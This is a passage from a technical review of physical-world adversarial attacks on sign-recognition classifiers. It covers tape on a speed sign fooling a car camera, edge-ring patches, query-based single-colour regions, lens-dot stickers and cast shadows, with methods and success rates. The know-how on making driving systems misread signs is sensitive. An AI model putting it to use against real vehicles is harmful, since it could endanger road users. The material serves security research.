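On cars with a certain version of Tesla's cruise control, the driver could double-tap a lever to adopt the speed limit the camera had read. When the camera had read the altered sign, the car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reports that both models sped up by 50 mph, but according to McAfee, the driver braked well before the car reached 85.

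McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the autumn of 2019. Neither announced plans to fix the existing system, and Tesla said it would not correct the problem in that generation of hardware. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled such cases. In very limited testing on a 2020 car, McAfee did not fool the latest version. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye cameras, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed limit signs at all.

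Mobileye also disputed that this was an attack, arguing that a person could read the altered sign as 85 too and that the camera was there to assist a human driver. It added that autonomous cars would check the camera against other data, such as maps. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), McAfee's head of threat research, Steve Povolny, calls it "quite improbable" that anyone would use the trick before cars were truly autonomous. The roboticist Missy Cummings takes the wider weakness more seriously, because an attacker needs access only to the car's surroundings, not its computer.

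### A misread sign or a different number

Whether the tape counts as an adversarial perturbation depends mainly on what people see. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats disagreement between human and machine as the defining feature of an adversarial attack, and tests for it with a survey in which 121 people judged whether images contained a real sign of a given type. For one earlier attack, in which the image included the word "STOP", 68% said yes, so the study did not count it as a proper attack. For the study's own fake signs, 21% said yes.

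McAfee did not publish a comparable test for the tape. According to The Drive, the team looked for changes that would leave the sign easily recognisable as a 35. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice any alteration, but someone who fails to notice the tape might read either number. It would have been more useful to ask drivers what speed limit they read at a normal distance and speed.

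A driver who read the sign as 85 would also be wrong about the legal limit, but might doubt such a number on an ordinary road. The camera system evidently did not reject it. It seems fairest to say that the tape partly changed a digit, and that the camera misread the result more readily than at least some people did. The tape fits the broad definition of a perturbation as a change chosen to cause an error, although nobody optimised its colour or shape.

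This case is limited evidence about region-level attacks in general. A black strip has very few degrees of freedom, and it worked here because a 3 already resembles an 8. Coarse shapes can be enough when two labels differ by a coarse shape, but the same strip could hardly turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign. For that change, Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers and a targeted search.

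### Published attacks on four recent cars

McAfee's attack worked on one generation of one camera. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test of three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. All three were hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from detecting a real sign. One was the detector version of RP2, and the other two came from papers published in 2019 and 2022. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers.

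The researchers prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the unknown models in the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, one recognised stop signs and speed limits, and two recognised only speed limits. That made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour in sunny weather. The cars recognised every clean sign.

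Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Both successes were on stop signs with the same car, one with RP2 and one with the 2019 attack. RP2's stickers had originally achieved a transfer rate of 18.9% outdoors against Faster R-CNN, so RP2 did far better than expected on this one car. The 2022 attack had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed on all four cars tested here.

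The group estimates that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, one of which the group did not test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how cars store detected signs in memory. Academic studies usually report the share of video frames in which an attack works, but three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its position, even if the researchers showed it for only one second and then hid it for a minute. A hiding attack therefore has to work during the entire approach, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that does not exist, has to work only once.

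If the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in any one stretch with probability x, the chances are

hiding: xᵐ  
appearing: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.8 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 33% of the time and appearing more than 99.9%. The group applied a more detailed version of this calculation to printed attacks filmed at up to 30 metres. Against the detectors they were designed for, RP2's success rate fell from an average of 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for a whole approach, and the 2019 attack's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and those close-range failures were enough to make its overall success rate low.

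The calculation treats the stretches as independent, but an attack that works in one stretch may be more likely to work in the next, so the true rates for hiding could be higher. The road tests also do not fully fit the explanation. All six attacks failed on the car that recognised only stop signs, even though it had no lasting memory of them, while the car that was fooled did have such a memory. This may be partly due to the scoring, which counted an attack as a failure if the car showed the stop sign at any time before passing it. Another likely cause is that the attacks transfer poorly to unfamiliar models. Wang and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers may tune recognition differently for each type of sign.

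Later tests support the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, printed images from a text-to-image model made two commercial systems report signs that were not there, with 97% success overall. In simulated tests on eight detectors, these images worked in 83% of cases on average. An older pixel-level design worked in 99% of cases on the detector it was made for, but in at most 20% on any of the others. This is consistent with the poor transfer of pixel-level patterns, though the new images also contain plenty of fine detail and are not region-level perturbations.

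Neither study reproduced the kind of error made by Eykholt's classifiers and McAfee's car, which mistook one real sign for another. Wang and colleagues left such attacks for later work, partly because the outcome would depend on whether a car lets a later reading replace an earlier one. Their low success rate therefore does not show that current cars would resist a strip of tape on a digit.

### Patches along the edge of a sign

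In their work on detectors, Eykholt and colleagues noticed that poor light, long distances and sharp angles left only a sign's shape, main colours and lettering visible. They suggested that to work in these conditions, an attack would have to alter those large features. A recent design changes the area around a sign's outline, but mainly to avoid covering the symbols that drivers look at.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confined the perturbation to a thin ring along the sign's edge. A segmentation model finds the outline, and a second network fills the ring with a pattern. On average, the ring covers less than 10% of the image. As in RP2, the region is fixed in advance and the pixels inside it can vary freely, but software bases the region's shape on the sign's outline rather than on the areas where the classifier is most sensitive.

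The training objective lowers the score of the correct label under random changes in angle, size and lighting. It also penalises colours and textures that differ from the surroundings, and includes a total variation term for smoothness. The texture and smoothness terms have little effect until the average colour is close to that of the background. Ji and colleagues did not test the attack without the total variation term, so its contribution is unknown.

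On digital images, the attack's best success rates during training were 80 to 92% against four sign classifiers. The rates varied a lot between training rounds, with lows of 31 to 52%. Because they were measured on the test images, choosing the best round makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be on new images. A wider ring worked better but hid more of the sign.

For the physical test, the group printed altered pictures of signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. All four classifiers had recognised the unaltered prints.

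| Classifier | Success with printed signs |
|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN (used to design the patches) | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 43.3% |

These rates apply only to selected examples, because the group printed the ones that had transferred best as image files. Success changed little with the angle but fell with distance, even within 1.5 metres. The small size of the prints may explain part of that fall. Blur may also contribute, as with the narrow strips around cars, because the ring is only about 5 pixels wide in an image 128 pixels wide.

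Ji and colleagues have not yet asked people whether they notice the ring. On a standard index of similarity to the original image, it scored 0.93, better than an attack that casts a shadow on the sign (0.82) but slightly worse than a conventional patch (0.96). The colour penalty starts only at a difference of 12, although they call anything above 10 on that scale clearly noticeable. A real sign would pose a further difficulty because the ring extends slightly beyond the sign's outline. In the printed pictures that part fell on paper, but on a road it would fall on whatever was behind the sign.

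## Single-colour regions found by querying the model

McAfee found its strip of tape by hand, removing stickers one at a time from a design computed for another classifier. Software can also search for such a shape. In *Region-Wise Attack*, Luo and Xu (2019) defined a perturbation by one colour, one position and one shape instead of individual pixel values, and searched for all three using only the model's outputs. They designed the attack for physical objects because earlier physical attacks, such as Eykholt's stickers, generally required knowledge of the model's internals.

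In *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, Fawzi and Frossard (2016) had already fooled a face-recognition network by placing three black rectangles over photographs of celebrities. They chose the rectangles by querying the network. The coordinates of two opposite corners defined each rectangle, so the search had 12 variables. At each of 1,000 steps, the search shifted the corners at random and was more likely to keep a shift that lowered the probability of the correct name. Fairly small rectangles made the network identify Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn, and in many cases a small box on the nose changed the predicted name. Fawzi and Frossard wanted to diagnose the network's weaknesses and did not report a success rate for the rectangles.

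### Halving the region

Luo and Xu's main search works from the top down. The classifier takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker picks a colour and fills the upper, lower, left and right halves of the image with it, one at a time. Each version takes one query. The attacker keeps the half that most lowers the true label's score, then divides that half in the same way.

| Halvings | Pixels in the region | Share of the image |
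|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 50% |
| 2 | 256 | 25% |
| 3 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 64 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 16 | 1.6% |

The 1.6% limit on area replaces the usual limit on each pixel's change.

With four candidates at each of six halvings, the search takes 24 queries per colour. Luo and Xu report 432 queries, which implies about 18 colours if the search completes all six halvings for each one.

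Six halvings can end in any of five shapes, from a strip of 16 by 1 pixels to a 4 by 4 square. Each shape has 64 possible positions, so the search picks one of 320 regions with 24 queries per colour. The number of queries depends only on the region's share of the image. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, six halvings also take 24 queries per colour and lead to regions such as a 28 by 28 square.

The attacker never goes back to a discarded half, so the search can miss the most sensitive small spot. The first comparison shows only which half of the picture the classifier relies on more, and that spot may be in the other half. The search also cannot find a region that lies across the middle of the image, where the object is in many photographs, because the first cuts split it.

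### Chosen labels, separate pieces and other shapes

To make the classifier output a chosen wrong label, Luo and Xu search from the bottom up, building the region from small areas that raise that label's score. The top-down search would probably work poorly here, because a picture half covered in flat colour rarely looks like any particular object. The chosen label's score is therefore likely to be close to zero for all four halves, and the attacker would learn little by comparing them.

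A second version of the attack lets the coloured area be split into separate pieces. This helps when the classifier relies on two distant parts of an object. Luo and Xu also propose trying circles and triangles once the search has found a suitable place, but they give no results for them.

None of these designs needs a smoothness penalty, because each region is a single flat colour. A rectangle of one colour has seven degrees of freedom, four for its corners and three for its colour, while a free perturbation of the same image has 3,072.

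### Success and colours on CIFAR-10

The following results are for untargeted attacks on image files from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives a wrong label.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| One region | 92.6% |
| Split regions | 97.4% |
| Exhaustive search | 93.2% |
| White-box baseline | 93.0% |

The exhaustive search needed 4,410 queries, about ten times as many as the halving search, and succeeded only 0.6 percentage points more often. Discarding half the remaining area at every step therefore reduced the success rate very little on these images. The attacker can try many colours, so a search that discards the wrong half with one colour can still succeed with another. Splitting the region had a larger effect, raising the success rate above that of the exhaustive search.

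Luo and Xu also varied the number of colours available to the attack. Success levelled off at about 80 colours in one case and about 40 in another. Trying all 80 colours on an image would take 1,920 queries, so an average of 432 would mean that the search usually succeeded early.

Forty to 80 colours is a coarse selection, since four levels each of red, green and blue give 64 combinations. An attacker could limit the set to colours that a printer or a supplier of adhesive vinyl can provide, and would then not need a non-printability score. However, these results don't show how far a colour can shift before the attack fails. A red that works on a given image may fail in shade, where it could appear as a different colour.

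### Misplacement and different photographs

Luo and Xu added two steps to make the attack more robust. The first favours regions that still work when they move slightly, since a person can't put a sticker exactly where the software put the region. The second uses varied photographs of the object, so that the region does not depend on one distance or angle. Both apply the reasoning of Expectation over Transformation to a handful of variables.

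If a stop sign 76 centimetres wide fills an image 32 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 2.4 centimetres, and a 4 by 4 pixel region corresponds to a sticker about 9.5 centimetres wide. Most people could place that sticker by hand to within a pixel, but a detector that crops the sign loosely could shift the region by more than that.

In a test described as blur, the two steps raised targeted success from 63.0% to 87.3%. They clearly helped, but the settings given for this test are amounts of added noise, from 0.01 to 0.1. Noise and blur affect a perturbation differently, and only blur should favour regions over scattered pixels. Random noise changes each pixel independently, whatever the pattern, so 16 scattered pixels should withstand it about as well as 16 joined ones. A blur that averages each 3 by 3 neighbourhood would treat them very differently:

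| Pattern of 16 changed pixels | Average change remaining at those pixels |
|---|---|
| 4 by 4 square | 69% |
| Strip 16 pixels long and 1 wide | 32% |
| Isolated pixels | 11% |

These values are calculated for a flat colour on a flat background. If the test did use noise, we can learn little from its results about the main physical advantage of a compact region. The table also shows that a connected area isn't always enough, because a narrow strip loses most of its contrast.

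Robustness also requires more queries. If the attacker checks every candidate region on ten photographs instead of one, the total rises from 432 queries to 4,320, roughly as many as the exhaustive search uses on a single image.

### Joined and scattered pixels

Luo and Xu's white-box baseline also used only regions, all of them black. Its score of 93.0% shows that a query attack with a choice of colours can match a white-box attack limited to black. The paper does not compare a region with a pixel-level perturbation of the same area under the same conditions, so it can't show how much effectiveness an attacker loses by using a single colour.

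Other experiments give a rough idea of how well attacks on scattered pixels work. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests BruSLeAttack, a query attack that changes scattered pixels, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier randomly scaled its raw outputs as a defence, to make the scores less useful to an attacker. BruSLeAttack still succeeded 83.1% of the time with 10 pixels and 94.1% with 30. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) attacked two adversarially trained classifiers by changing 24 scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers then made errors on 85.7% and 81.0% of images.

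Luo and Xu's 92.6% for 16 joined pixels is in the same range, but their classifier lacked these defences. Scattered pixels would probably have done better on an undefended classifier, which would mean that joining the pixels into a single region weakens the attack. This comparison is loose because the networks differ.

Croce and colleagues also ran both kinds of attack on the same two ImageNet classifiers. Both attacks search for a location and colours through random changes, much as Square Attack does, using up to 10,000 queries each.

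| Perturbation | Share of the image | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered pixels | 0.1% | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| One patch of 20 by 20 pixels | 0.8% | 87.8% | 79.5% |

The first row gives the classifier's error rate, which slightly overstates success because it includes images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Even so, joining the pixels into one patch made the attack less successful, although the patch covered eight times the area. Part of the difference comes from the search. With access to gradients, a same-sized patch succeeded on 98.3% of images for VGG-16 but only 82.2% for ResNet-50, so the patch itself seems to be the main limit on ResNet-50.

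This cost applies to image files. On a real object, a camera would average away most of the effect of fifty isolated pixels.

### Flat strokes against free pixels

Seven years later, *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) came closest to making the missing comparison. It built perturbations from thin, single-colour rectangles and compared them with two attacks that set pixels freely: Patch-RS, the patch attack from *Sparse-RS*, and IMPACT, which optimises both the shapes and the contents of several irregular patches.

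For untargeted attacks with about 1% of the image covered, each stroke is 24 pixels long and one pixel wide. The attack generates 25 strokes with random positions and angles, queries the model with each, and keeps the best. It repeats this until the strokes cover the permitted area, which takes about 21 strokes if none overlap. It then removes one stroke at a time and looks for a better replacement. For targeted attacks, the strokes are 6 pixels long, so about 84 fit into the same area.

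The table gives success rates on 500 ImageNet photographs with up to 10,000 queries. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, while the other two classifiers are convolutional.

| Classifier | Goal | Flat strokes | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any wrong label | 92.8% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| VGG-16 | Any wrong label | 100% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Any wrong label | 95.8% | 88.4% | 86.2% |
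| ResNet-50 | Chosen label | 31.8% | 38.4% | 10.8% |
| VGG-16 | Chosen label | 71.8% | 27.6% | 16.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Chosen label | 69.6% | 30.6% | 9.2% |

Using flat colour did not put the strokes at a disadvantage in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks, only IMPACT outperformed them, and only on ResNet-50. With a limited number of queries, it may be easier to optimise a few parameters per stroke than hundreds of independent pixels. The untargeted attack on VGG-16 took 231 queries on average, enough to place nine strokes, so the classifier usually failed well before the strokes filled the permitted area.

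Two features of the experiment limit the comparison. First, the strokes are spread over the image, while Patch-RS has to keep all its pixels together, so the Patch-RS result mixes the effects of flat colour and of spreading the pixels out. IMPACT is the fairer comparison because it can also use several pieces, and its untargeted results were closer to those of the strokes. Second, the area limit is approximate. Gupta and colleagues' attack stops adding strokes when the average coverage across a batch of images reaches 1%, so individual images can exceed 1%. If the average includes easy images that needed only a few strokes, the difficult ones may have received considerably more.

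The strokes also have finer detail than a single compact region. Twenty-one separate strokes have a total perimeter of 1,050 pixel sides, compared with about 90 for a single square of the same area, so at equal contrast their total variation is nearly 12 times as high. A stroke one pixel wide loses half its contrast when the camera is twice as far away. Gupta and colleagues note that the strokes resemble scratches or simple markings but do not assume that anyone could reproduce them physically.

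### A chosen label needs more than one flat shape

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) compared single-colour and textured patches on ImageNet. The single-colour attack used three rectangles. A small neural network proposed their positions, sizes and colours, and learned from the classifier's scores and a penalty on the area covered. The textured attack placed up to eight or ten square patches, each cut from a synthetic texture. For targeted attacks, the texture imitated the chosen class.

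The table gives averages over four classifiers. For the textured patches, it uses the version in which each patch covers 2% of the image.

| Goal | Patches | Success | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Single colour | 100% | 5.4% |
| Any wrong label | Textured | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Chosen label | Single colour | 26.5% | 17.1% |
| Chosen label | Textured | 97.7% | 7.8% |

For the untargeted attacks, the success rate is the classifier's error rate, which includes images it misclassified before the attack. The single-colour patches also needed about ten times as many queries in those attacks, around 9,700 compared with fewer than 1,000.

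Yang and colleagues attribute the targeted results to a single-colour patch removing information from the image without adding any. Covering a dog's head may stop a classifier from recognising a dog, but it doesn't make the picture look like a lionfish. However, colour seems to add something, because choosing the colours instead of using grey reduced the area needed for untargeted attacks from 6.7% to 5.4% in their own results. Gupta's flat strokes also reached a chosen label in about 70% of cases on two classifiers while covering around 1% of the image. The explanation seems to hold for a few large rectangles, but dozens of small flat pieces can together form a texture.

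Luo and Xu's targeted results on CIFAR-10 may not generalise to ImageNet, which has 999 wrong labels for each image instead of nine. A single patch that can change a small image's label to another of ten classes may have no chance of producing one particular label among a thousand. Luo and Xu's area limit of 1.6% may not carry over either, since Yang's three rectangles needed more than three times that percentage even for untargeted attacks.

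Classifiers defended against fine perturbations may be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to single-colour regions. Yang and colleagues attacked a network that combined adversarial training with a step that removes noise from its internal features. Single-colour rectangles reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to zero while covering an average of 0.48% of the image, about a tenth of the area required for ordinary networks. This fits the earlier finding that such defences do little against low-frequency changes.

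### Query attacks on a real stop sign

Luo and Xu ran only a few tests of their attack on real signs. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) tested a query attack physically on a much larger scale, against the German sign classifier that Eykholt and colleagues had used. The attacker sees only the classifier's output label, not its scores. This makes the search harder, because changing one region rarely changes the label, so most queries would return no useful information.

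Feng and colleagues measure how often the attack works over 100 simulated views with different angles, crops, lighting and blur. This success rate rises or falls gradually as the perturbation changes. They start with a picture of the target sign laid over the real one, which usually produces the target label. Software then removes the overlay in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, keeping those that most affect the success rate, and adjusts the colours of what remains.

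The blocks make the outline coarse enough for stickers, but the colours inside it can vary freely at a resolution of 32 by 32 for the whole image. The attack is therefore a query-based version of a patch with freely chosen pixels. Across all 1,806 pairs of real and target signs, the perturbations covered 16.6% of the image on average, worked in 77.8% of simulated views, and required 126,000 queries per pair.

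When each measurement used a single view and blocks were removed in random order, the number of queries fell to 572, close to the 432 that Luo and Xu report, but the attacks then worked in only 19.9% of simulated views. An attack that takes a few hundred queries to fool a classifier on an image file may therefore need hundreds of times as many to keep working when the viewpoint changes. A single-colour region has far fewer variables than Feng's stickers and could need fewer queries, but Luo and Xu's figure does not show how many it would need.

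For the physical test, the group put printed stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 14 positions, outdoors and under two kinds of indoor lighting. One design was meant to make the model classify the sign as a 30 km/h speed limit, and the other as a pedestrian warning.

| Target label | Share of the image covered | Photographs | Drive-by video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 8.6% | 201 of 210 (95.7%) | 97.5% |
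| Pedestrians | 10.3% | 198 of 210 (94.3%) | 82.1% |

Software located and cropped the sign in the photographs, so the attack, unlike Eykholt's main test, did not depend on careful cropping by hand. But the stickers used many colours and covered five to seven times the area that Luo and Xu allowed. The results show that an attacker can prepare a reliable targeted sign attack using only queries, though not with a single plain shape.

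## Dots on a camera lens and shadows on a sign

Attackers made most of the perturbations described so far coarse by adding a penalty, fixing a mask or allowing only flat colours. Some physical media, however, can't carry fine detail. A speck on a camera lens appears in the picture as a large blurred disc, and a card held up in sunlight darkens part of a sign by roughly the same factor throughout. Two attacks used these effects and needed no smoothness penalty. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) fooled an image classifier with blurred discs in *Adversarial camera stickers*, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) did so with shadows in *Shadows can be Dangerous*.

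### How a speck becomes a disc

A camera focused on a distant scene cannot also focus on the surface of its own lens, so a small opaque dot there slightly dims a wide area of the image instead of completely hiding a small one. Li and colleagues found that below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot makes the blurred disc in the image more transparent but no smaller. The lens therefore sets a minimum size for any detail in the perturbation. *AdvRain* (2023), which presents a later attack with raindrop-like dots, likewise describes the possible perturbations as blurry dots without high-frequency patterns.

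Li and colleagues model each dot as a blend of its colour γ with the image:

new colour = (1 − α) · old colour + α · γ  
α = α_max · exp(−(s²/r²)^β)

Here s is the pixel's distance from the dot's centre, r the effective radius, and α_max the opacity at the centre. The exponent β controls the edge, which is gradual at β = 1 and becomes sharp as β grows. One of the paper's illustrations uses an opacity of 0.3, a radius of 40 pixels and β = 1, which gives these values:

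| Distance from the centre (pixels) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the dot's colour in the blend | 30% | 23% | 11% | 3% | 0.5% |

With these settings, even a black dot over a white background changes the difference between neighbouring pixels by less than 2 levels out of 255. Averaging small blocks of pixels, which erases a checkerboard, would hardly affect the dot. The dot also stays the same size in the image however far away the object is, whereas a sticker on the object shrinks with distance. But the object moves around behind the dots, so one arrangement has to work for many positions and sizes.

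### Fitting the model to real dots

The full model has eight values per dot: three for colour, two for position, and one each for radius, opacity and edge. Most combinations of these values are impossible to produce with a printed dot. Earlier attackers penalised unprintable colours. Li and colleagues instead made real dots first and restricted the attack to what they had observed.

The researchers printed single dots on transparent film and photographed the same scene with and without each one, keeping the camera still. Software then adjusted their model of the dots to maximise the structural similarity between the simulated and real pictures. From 50 dots, they obtained one shared setting for radius, opacity and edge, and a formula for how printed colours appear through the lens. They kept the ten colours that most often caused errors when used for a single, randomly placed dot.

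After this fitting, the attacker chooses only a position and one of ten colours for each dot. Six dots have 18 free values, compared with 150,528 for an unrestricted perturbation of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

Software searches for the best arrangement one dot at a time. For each dot, it tries 2,025 positions in all ten colours (20,250 options) and keeps the option that works best at making the model classify photographs of the chosen object as the target label. It cycles through the dots until the result stops improving, then fine-tunes their positions with gradients. Using gradients makes the attack white-box, although the main search needs only the model's outputs.

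### Results through the lens

Li and colleagues tested their attack on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They added six simulated dots to image files, then measured how often the classifier gave the target label and how far its accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy is the closest available measure of untargeted success, because they designed every attack for a particular label.

| Object → target label | Correct without dots | Correct with dots | Target label with dots |
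|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard → mouse | 85% | 48% | 36% |
| Street sign → guitar pick | 64% | 32% | 34% |
| Street sign → 50 other labels (average) | 64% | 18% | 33% |
| 50 objects → 50 other labels (average) | 74% | 42% | 31% |

The success rate for getting a keyboard classified as a mouse rose with the number of dots, from 27.9% with one to 34.2% with five and 49.6% with ten. One dot was therefore more than half as effective as ten, though a mouse is an easy target for a picture of a keyboard because the two often appear together. The 49.6% figure, which also appears in the paper's abstract, comes from tests on image files. The printed stickers had only six dots, to keep them inconspicuous.

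For the physical test, the group fixed printed stickers to a camera and filmed 1,000-frame videos of objects from various angles and distances.

| Object | Target label | Target label given | Correct label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Stop sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

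On average, the stickers produced the target label in 53% of frames and some wrong label in 73%. These rates are higher than for the image files, probably because each video shows one object in one setting, while the ImageNet photographs vary much more. The 73% includes errors the classifier would have made anyway, which can't be separated out because Li and colleagues give no results for the same objects filmed through a clean lens. The targeted rate is therefore better evidence that the pattern matters, as it was for the eyeglass frames and sign stickers.

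Physical limits made the attack less effective. With all eight values of each dot free to vary, a simulated pattern made the classifier label street signs as "projector" 83% of the time, but it needed nearly opaque dots in colours that no printed film could produce.

### Darkening a triangle

Zhong and colleagues attacked traffic-sign classifiers by casting a shadow on the sign. To simulate the shadow, they converted the image to the LAB colour system, which separates lightness (L) from colour (A and B), and multiplied L by a factor k inside a triangle. In 400 photographs of real shadows, lightness in the shaded areas averaged 0.43 times its value outside the shadow, while the two colour values fell by only 1% and 10%. The attacker first cast an arbitrary shadow on the object to measure k, then searched for the six coordinates of the triangle's corners.

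A card could have a more complicated outline, but Zhong and colleagues kept to triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural and are harder to cast. In image files, replacing triangles with nine-edged polygons raised the success rate from 98.0% to 99.6% on one classifier and from 90.8% to 97.6% on the other.

The Sun's apparent width also limits how detailed a shadow can be. The Sun is about half a degree wide, so a shadow's edge has a half-lit border about 9 millimetres wide for every metre between the card and the sign. Teeth or holes much finer than that would blur together. With a card one metre away from a 60-centimetre sign, the border is less than half a pixel wide in a 32 by 32 pixel image, so the classifier still receives a shape with fairly sharp edges. In this respect a shadow is more like a sticker than a dot on a lens, although unlike a sticker it leaves the sign's lettering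 visible.

### Particle swarm search

Zhong and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only the classifier's scores. They first tried to estimate gradients from queries, but this worked badly, probably because the corners move in whole pixels and each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. They used particle swarm optimisation instead, a search method modelled on flocks of birds looking for food:

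1. Software creates a set of random triangles, called particles. Each has six coordinates x and a speed v for each coordinate.
2. It queries the classifier with every shadowed image and records the score of the correct label. Lower is better.
3. It stores the best position that each particle has had so far, p, and the best that any particle has had, g.
4. It moves each particle partly in its old direction, partly towards p and partly towards g.
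5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the classifier gives a wrong label or the search reaches its limit.

In its usual form, step 4 is

v ← w·v + a·(p − x) + b·(g − x), then x ← x + v

where w is fixed and the software draws a and b at random each time. Suppose one corner is at x = 10 and moving by 2, with p = 14 and g = 20. If w, a and b are all 0.5, the new speed is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, and the corner moves to 18. The random weights help the particles explore different places between the good solutions. If a search fails, software starts again with new triangles, up to five times in all.

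### Success on signs

The digital tests used two classifiers, LISA-CNN for American signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. Eykholt and colleagues had attacked the same designs with stickers. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave any wrong label. Zhong and colleagues left out pictures in which the sign was already dark. The table gives the success rates for shadows of different strengths and the average number of queries per successful attack.

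| Lightness factor k | LISA-CNN | Queries | GTSRB-CNN | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark) | 100% | 27 | 97.4% | 98 |
| 0.43 (average) | 98.2% | 91 | 90.5% | 127 |
| 0.60 | 88.8% | 196 | 80.4% | 232 |
| 0.70 (faint) | 72.7% | 293 | 66.7% | 343 |

The shadow attack uses only 27 queries on average, which allows little optimisation, so a fairly large share of very dark triangles must fool LISA-CNN without much refinement. It also has no limit on area, whereas Luo and Xu's attack is limited to 1.6%, so the two are hard to compare. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) later extended the shadow attack to Street View images of real signs.

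For physical tests, Zhong and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, with ten random variations in brightness, perspective, blur and shadow strength. They then ran a second search to make the classifier repeat the same wrong label across views. Outdoors, they shaded an American 25 mph sign with a piece of cardboard and filmed it while moving towards it. The classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames, and as 35 mph in 95.9% of them. A majority vote over successive frames, which Lu and colleagues had proposed as a defence in 2017, would therefore have produced the wrong label.

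Indoors, they lit four speed limit signs with a torch in a dark stairwell. The classifier misread 95 to 100% of the frames, and the most common wrong label accounted for 71 to 93%. In the outdoor test, they marked the sign by hand in every frame before classification, so no detector had to find it. They also report no video with an unoptimised shadow of the same size, which would have been a useful control because very dark triangles fooled LISA-CNN so easily in image files.

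Zhong and colleagues could not make their shadow attack produce a wrong label chosen in advance. They suggest that a shadow changes an image in too few ways, which agrees with the poor targeted results for a few flat rectangles on ImageNet. Li's attack with translucent dots did produce chosen labels with only 18 values, but it used ten colours and a white-box search.

### Access to the camera or to the light

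To use a lens sticker, an attacker must have access to the victim's camera and know the model. The dots then appear in every picture the camera takes, so nobody has to touch the objects being photographed. Each sticker is designed to change the label of one kind of object, so the attack is universal only in a limited sense. Li and colleagues do not report how the same dots affect other objects. They expected people to mistake the dots for dust but did not test this. Larger lens attachments are more obvious. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) describes a device held on by suction cups, and a driver would notice the device more easily on a car's front camera than on a side one.

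A shadow requires no access to the camera or contact with the sign, and it leaves no trace once the card is removed. But the card has to be between the sign and a single strong light. Weak light makes the shadow faint, and other light sources fill it in. In sunlight, the shadow also moves, because the Sun moves about a quarter of a degree across the sky each minute. When sunlight hits the sign squarely, the shadow of a card one metre away moves about 4 millimetres a minute. It moves faster when the light hits at an angle.

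Zhong and colleagues simulated the shadow's movement on eight German signs for an attack designed for 8:30 a.m. The errors lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. In one example, the classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 from 8:28:07 to 8:30:06, then as 20 until 8:30:52, and read it correctly before and after. They present this short duration as a way to limit an attack to rush hour, but it also makes a fixed card harmless for almost the whole day.

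Wang, Chou and colleagues describe optical attacks in general as fragile in *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples*. In their 2025 comparison, the success rate of a reflected-light attack against the models used to design it fell from 41% at an angle of 15 degrees to 19% at 45 degrees, while that of a patch attack fell from 41% to 30%. However, they printed the altered images on paper and photographed the prints, so the test shows how well a picture of reflected light survives being photographed, rather than how well the attack works when the light is cast on an object.

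### Training on shadowed images

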